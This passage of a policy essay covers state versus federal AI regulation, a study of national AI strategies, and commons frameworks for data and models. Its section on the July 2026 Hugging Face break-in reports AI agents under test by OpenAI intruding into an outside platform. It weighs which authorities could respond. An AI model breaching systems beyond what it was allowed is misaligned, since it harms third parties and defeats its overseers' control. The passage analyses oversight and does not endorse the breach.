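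Defenders often describe the states as laboratories, a comparison that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. They also doubt that Congress will regulate AI. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from that year's budget bill. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, opposed such a ban when Congress seemed unable to act itself. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, to prevent what his administration called a "chaotic patchwork". Some free-market advocates also object to a single national standard. *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, published in The Daily Economy, describes it as a threat to innovation.

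Frazier's point weakens the comparison of states to laboratories for laws that regulate how models are trained. If every state receives the same model, researchers cannot compare a state that regulates training with one that does not. But many laws do not require changes to the model. Texas bans certain intentional misuses of AI and lets companies try out products under relaxed rules for up to 36 months. New York requires developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, which a company can do without training a second model. States can also vary their rules on hiring software or driverless cars and compare the results.

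This fits Elinor Ostrom's police studies, in which the best size for a department depended on the task. Rules on how developers train their most powerful models probably need a national or international authority, while states can regulate many of the models' uses. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) observe in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that Congress has had to divide authority between the federal government and the states many times over the past century. In *Federalism & Algorithms*, Rubenstein considers it an open question whether the current patchwork is desirable and proposes a research agenda on what he calls AI federalism.

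*A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, proposes a similar division of work. It calls for strong federal standards on defense, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. States and local governments would keep authority over local effects, especially the electricity and water that data centers use. The essay also criticizes attempts to cancel state laws by executive order without Congress. The proposal is polycentric in substance, but its categories overlap. A hospital's AI system, for instance, may be part of critical infrastructure and also subject to state medical rules.

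### Who could act on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The analysis below covers whether the authorities concerned had the information and power to act in that case, and whether they worked together. It is based on the program's theory but is not the program's own.

OpenAI had the most of both, since it ran the test, held the records and could have stopped it. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) see a new problem for policymakers, because the harm occurred before anyone outside the company had access to the models. A regulator that examines products only when they go on sale would have acted too late to prevent it.

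METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August, which gave outsiders a second account of events. But METR has no legal power to demand records, so it depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and it could not impose a penalty.

California could sue OpenAI but may have had no right to early notice of the attack. Its 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so an intrusion that harms only computer systems may not qualify. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court can award damages and order changes, but the suit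 came four months after the attack.

The European Commission had a stronger claim to information. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The scope of this duty depends on how "serious incident" is defined, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Commission's powers to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their providers took effect only on August 2, after the break-in. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) adds that some lawyers think the law exempts such tests as research.

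President Trump had already issued an executive order on AI cybersecurity on June 2, as the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, notes. On September 29 he and leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These auditors could see problems during testing that regulators now learn about afterward, but the companies will choose and pay the auditors.

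So far these look like separate actions, though officials may have exchanged information privately. Several centers did respond, and an inactive one could not block the others. But they all acted after the damage and relied heavily on what OpenAI disclosed, so having several centers gave less protection against a mistaken or incomplete account than it might seem to.

The case also shows a weakness in voluntary cooperation. MacCarthy and Beier describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down for safety may fall permanently behind. In the ten-firm example, each firm kept paying because cheating would have lost it all later gains. That threat would not deter a company that expects to win a permanent lead by cutting corners. Stopping such a company takes at least one authority that can impose the same rule on every leading developer. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers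 to oversee the development of scientific protocols for AI research, which could become such a rule if governments enforced them.

Enforcement would still depend on timely information, and McGinnis's search for missing institutions is useful here. The most obvious gap is the lack of a common incident report that goes to every authority with power to act. California's law offers a starting point because it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. To cover a case like Hugging Face, the federal rule would have to include accidents during testing, and American officials would need an agreement to share the reports with the European Commission.

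## Research on national AI strategies and on data as a shared resource

In *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?*, Shackelford, Asare and colleagues (2022) examined more than forty national AI strategies, the documents in which governments set out their aims and plans for AI. They looked for recurring principles to find out whether governments are moving toward common AI rules. Principles that many governments already accept could become international norms and eventually customary international law. Customary law binds states without a treaty once most of them follow a practice consistently and regard it as a legal duty.

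### How the authors compared the strategies

The researchers chose seven themes: transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fairness, human-centered design and public benefit. They drew up a list of keywords for each from earlier literature. The accountability list, for example, includes "liability", "audit" and "oversight". A computer program then counted the keywords in 27 of the strategies. The researchers included only one document per country so that governments with several publications would not skew the results. They left out regional strategies such as the European Union's, and countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which had an AI minister and a website but no strategy document they could find.

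They used the counts as a rough proxy for what each government emphasized, and also read the documents for meaning and context. They published their word lists, so other researchers can repeat the counts on newer strategies.

### Agreement on benefits, disagreement on security and privacy

Public benefit and accountability were by far the most prominent of the seven themes. The most commonly cited benefits were in healthcare, education and transportation. India's government, for instance, hoped that AI would bring medical care to people who lack it. On accountability, governments agreed that AI needs a responsible framework but had different plans for one. Denmark planned a working group to look for gaps in existing law, Russia wanted a flexible regulatory system by 2030, and China proposed a two-tier system to supervise AI from design to use.

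Shackelford and colleagues concluded that governments devote similar amounts of text to each theme, and called this "a strong impetus for global collaboration and norm creation".

They found more disagreement when they read the documents than the counts had shown. China, Singapore and South Korea wanted to use AI to improve security. China's plans included biometric identification and video analysis for the police, while Singapore aimed to automate immigration checks for every traveler. French and Canadian documents warned that such uses can lead to mass surveillance. The researchers attribute the split to different cultural attitudes toward collective security and individual privacy.

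The authors thought national AI strategies probably differed most on privacy. Finland planned a law to make data available to businesses, with less emphasis on protecting it, and Russia's strategy did not mention privacy rights. Canada appeared to care most about privacy, but the document the authors counted for Canada was a consultation by its privacy commissioner, which would naturally discuss privacy more than a general AI strategy does.

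### Whether similar wording shows agreement

Word counts measure how much attention a strategy gives a topic, but not how firmly a government has committed to acting on it. The paper reports that the American AI Initiative of 2019 contained few firm commitments, no measurable milestones and no new funding, and a keyword count cannot detect these gaps. A count also cannot distinguish support from opposition. A plan to buy AI security products for the police and a warning about the same products both add to the total for "security".

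Many of the keywords are also too common to identify a theme. The public-benefit list includes "public", "economy", "education" and "services", so a sentence about training more programmers can count as public benefit. The accountability list includes "model", which in a document about AI often means the technology itself. The authors acknowledge that "public" often referred to the public sector, that "private" mostly referred to companies, and that much of Japan's score for human-centered design came from "human resources".

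The lists also differ in length, with more than thirty entries for accountability and fewer than ten for human-centered design. The authors report that "human" was by far the most common keyword, with over 500 uses, yet human-centered design came far behind accountability. Part of that gap is probably due to the number of words they searched for under each.

Another problem is that longer documents had more influence on the result, because the authors added together the counts from all the documents to find the leading themes. The strategies ranged from 3,214 to 65,708 words. The invented example below has ten countries and two themes, and keywords make up 2 percent of every document.

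| Strategy | Public-benefit keywords | Privacy keywords | Public benefit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country's, 60,000 words | 900 | 300 | 75% |
| Each of the nine others, 4,000 words | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| All ten added together | 1,080 | 840 | 56% |

Public benefit is the most common theme in the combined count, although nine of the ten governments wrote three times as much about privacy. Averaging the ten countries' shares instead would put public benefit at 30 percent. The paper also graphs the themes by country, which is a better basis for judging agreement. But researchers would have to compare earlier strategies with later ones to show that governments are converging.

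Some of the documents are also weak evidence of what states do. The New Zealand report came from the AI Forum of New Zealand, a nonprofit association, and the Mexican one from a project for the British embassy. The authors also credit New Zealand with three rules for AI that Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, proposed in a New York Times opinion piece. Customary law depends on the conduct and legal views of states, and none of these sources can represent a state.

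Shackelford and colleagues warn that principles can become meaningless if governments define them too loosely, and that someone has to decide what counts as fair. They also note that the effects of national cybersecurity strategies remain unclear, even though these are older than AI strategies. Because AI crosses borders, they expect separate national, local and corporate efforts to help only if coordinated. Their data cannot show whether that coordination exists. Two governments might use the same words because they negotiated, because both copied the OECD's 2019 principles, or by coincidence.

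### Laws passed since the study

The study is now mainly useful as a record of what governments said between about 2017 and 2020. It found no country with a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI. The European Union has since adopted its AI Act, which binds all 27 members. For countries such as Finland and Denmark, that law now matters more than the national strategies the study examined. The study excluded EU documents.

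Governments that had endorsed the same OECD principles and used similar language in their AI strategies later chose different policies. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to label some AI-generated content and manage the risks of high-impact systems. Japan's 2025 law mostly promotes AI and sets no fines. In the United States, President Biden issued an order in 2023 requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

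### The Governing Knowledge Commons framework

Shackelford and colleagues also suggest that governments might do better with strategies for data than for AI, because otherwise they will keep chasing the latest technology. Workshop scholars already had a method for studying shared data. It grew out of Elinor Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework, a set of standard questions for comparing how groups govern a resource.

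Ostrom and her colleagues began applying that framework to shared knowledge in 2007, according to the Ostrom Workshop's *Governing the management or production of knowledge commons*. She and Charlotte Hess divided a knowledge resource into facilities, artifacts and ideas, as described in Creating Commons' *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons (KC)*. A library is a facility, a book is an artifact, and the argument in the book is an idea, which, unlike the other two, cannot fill up or wear out.

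The legal scholars Michael Madison, Brett Frischmann and Katherine Strandburg then developed the Governing Knowledge Commons framework. Madison (2024), in *Knowledge Commons*, traces it to law journal articles from 2009 and 2010. In this framework, a knowledge commons is information, data or know-how that a community shares and manages under its own rules. Frischmann and Strandburg (2019), in *Knowledge Commons*, describe the framework as a template for case studies that researchers can compare. The framework does not predict which rules will work.

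### Common Voice as an example

The framework's questions cover the resource, the community, the rules and the outcomes, in that order. Common Voice, a collection of speech recordings that Mozilla started in 2017, shows how the questions work. Volunteers read sentences aloud, other volunteers check the recordings, and developers use them to train speech recognition software.

The resource includes the recordings, the sentences and the website that collects them. As with software, copying does not use up the recordings, but storage and volunteers' time are limited.

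The community consists of the speakers, the checkers, Mozilla's staff and the developers who use the data. Many of these developers never record or check anything, even though they may benefit most.

The rules include formal terms and informal habits. Speakers dedicate their recordings to the public domain, a recording counts as valid once two listeners approve it, and people who download the data agree not to identify the speakers. Volunteers do much of the work for their own languages, but Mozilla runs the site and has the final say over the rules. *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* describes two other options, letting members vote on important questions themselves or having them elect representatives to manage daily business.

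Outcomes include the number of languages covered, the quality of the recordings and who benefits from them. These outcomes also affect the resource and the community. For example, if most of the recorded speakers of one language are young men, software trained on their recordings may understand older women poorly. Older women would then have less reason to use the software or add their own voices, and the next version of the dataset could be just as unbalanced.

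This feedback is one of the main differences from the framework for natural resources. Fish exist before fishers agree on any rules, but the Common Voice recordings exist only because the project's rules attracted speakers. In the newer framework, people's decisions can therefore change the resource and the community, as Shackelford explains in *Governing the Internet of Everything*. The framework also treats rules and outcomes as hard to separate. For example, free access to the recordings is both a rule of Common Voice and one of its aims.

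Success is also harder to define for a dataset than for a fishery, which has failed if the fish are gone. A dataset can survive and still disappoint the people who made it. Speakers of a small language, for example, might object if a company sold software trained on their voices and gave them nothing. The CARE principles for Indigenous data, which call for collective benefit and community control, would let such a group restrict access. A public-domain dedication removes that option, so researchers have to decide whether wide use or community control matters more.

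### How Workshop scholars have used the framework

In *Governing the Internet of Everything*, Shackelford applies each part of the framework to internet-connected devices. He finds private goods such as smart speakers, public goods such as national defense, and online groups that set their own terms of entry. The parts affect one another. For example, attackers built the Mirai botnet from insecure household devices and used it to crash important internet services, so an owner's neglect harmed people with no connection to the device.

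Shackelford writes that the internet's size, more than four billion users by October 2018, stretches the framework's usefulness, which is why most researchers study smaller groups of users. He also says the criteria for judging success are largely undefined. His recommendations include industry councils and blockchains, although he notes that no blockchain had yet grown large enough to search the whole web. The chapter classifies the problems well but does not compare cases to find out which remedies work.

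Such cases are the strength of *The Environmental Knowledge Commons* (2026), which Raymond, Shackelford and Steinberg edited with Michael Mattioli, a law professor at Indiana. Its chapters cover subjects such as satellite data, Detroit's stormwater and shared patents for green technology. In the conclusion, Raymond, Shackelford and colleagues (2026) compare how groups balance openness with protection. For instance, public wildlife data can help poachers as well as conservationists, and companies that share patents fear losing their advantage over competitors.

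AI appears in the conclusion mainly as a subject for future research, but Jorge Contreras's chapter on patents is relevant to it. He warns that patent commons can fade once early enthusiasm wanes, and recommends a narrower technical focus and better ways to track who uses the patents. Developers who release a model's weights similarly may not know who has used the model or for what, which makes it hard to show funders that the model is worth maintaining.

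In *Collective Action and Public Participation in AI*, Kouper, Jolley and colleagues (2025) apply the framework to AI itself. They argue that, depending on its context, AI can be a private good, a public good or a club good, which only members can use. As a knowledge resource, it can benefit the wider public, but its owners can also enclose it, and Kouper and colleagues consider this risk greater in developing countries. The abstract outlines a plan to examine how documents from the United Nations, the World Economic Forum and the American government describe AI's data, models and communities, but it reports no results. The conference program lists Inna Kouper under Indiana University and USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and does not mention the Workshop, so the paper is best treated as related work from the same university.

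Few of these works use the framework to test a claim. In *Governing knowledge commons in information science*, Uba and Sanfilippo (2025) find a similar pattern in their field, where knowledge commons are more prominent as a concept than as a robust theory.

### A taxonomy from outside the Workshop

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026), a researcher at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, divides AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, energy, and the shared knowledge that developers use to build and evaluate systems. He assesses how well existing institutions fulfill each of Ostrom's eight design principles in each layer. He finds that the data layer is the most developed and that the biggest gaps are in energy and in graduated sanctions. Most groups can punish a member who breaks the rules only by expelling it.

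The grid makes gaps easier to see than separate case studies do. But Garrido-Merchán assigned the ratings by judgment and calls the result a map, not a measurement. He also assumes that principles drawn from fisheries and pastures suit every layer. For example, he rates open datasets such as Common Voice as strong on boundaries although anyone may use them, which stretches the meaning of Ostrom's first principle.

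His main conclusion is that shared AI lasts only when a community governs several layers together. If volunteers share a dataset but depend on one company's computers, the company can still decide what they build. His leading example is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model. The BigScience collaboration trained it on a publicly funded supercomputer and released its weights in 2022. BLOOM shows that a large group can build a model across several layers, but it is weak evidence that such arrangements last. BigScience's organizers planned a one-year workshop, whereas some institutions Ostrom studied had lasted for centuries.

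### Models that one company owns

The framework fits poorly when a single company controls a model. Customers may form a community and exchange advice, but they cannot change the rules, see the training data or stop the company from withdrawing the model. A researcher could fill in every part of the framework and learn little except that the company decides. Research on contracts, competition and regulation would probably be more useful.

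Publishing the weights does not fully solve this problem. Garrido-Merchán cites research by David Widder and colleagues, who argue that many supposedly open systems still depend on undisclosed data and on computing power that few others can afford. Users can alter their own copies of such a model but have no say in how the company trains the next one.

Competitors can share knowledge about models that they keep closed. In a shared register of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, the reports would be a clear resource, and developers, outside evaluators and regulators would form an identifiable community. Members would need rules on what to report and who may read the reports. Full details of a flaw could help attackers as well as defenders, much as wildlife data can help poachers, so some readers might receive only a summary. A company might also withhold its most embarrassing incidents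 while learning from everyone else's, and a voluntary group could do little beyond expelling it.
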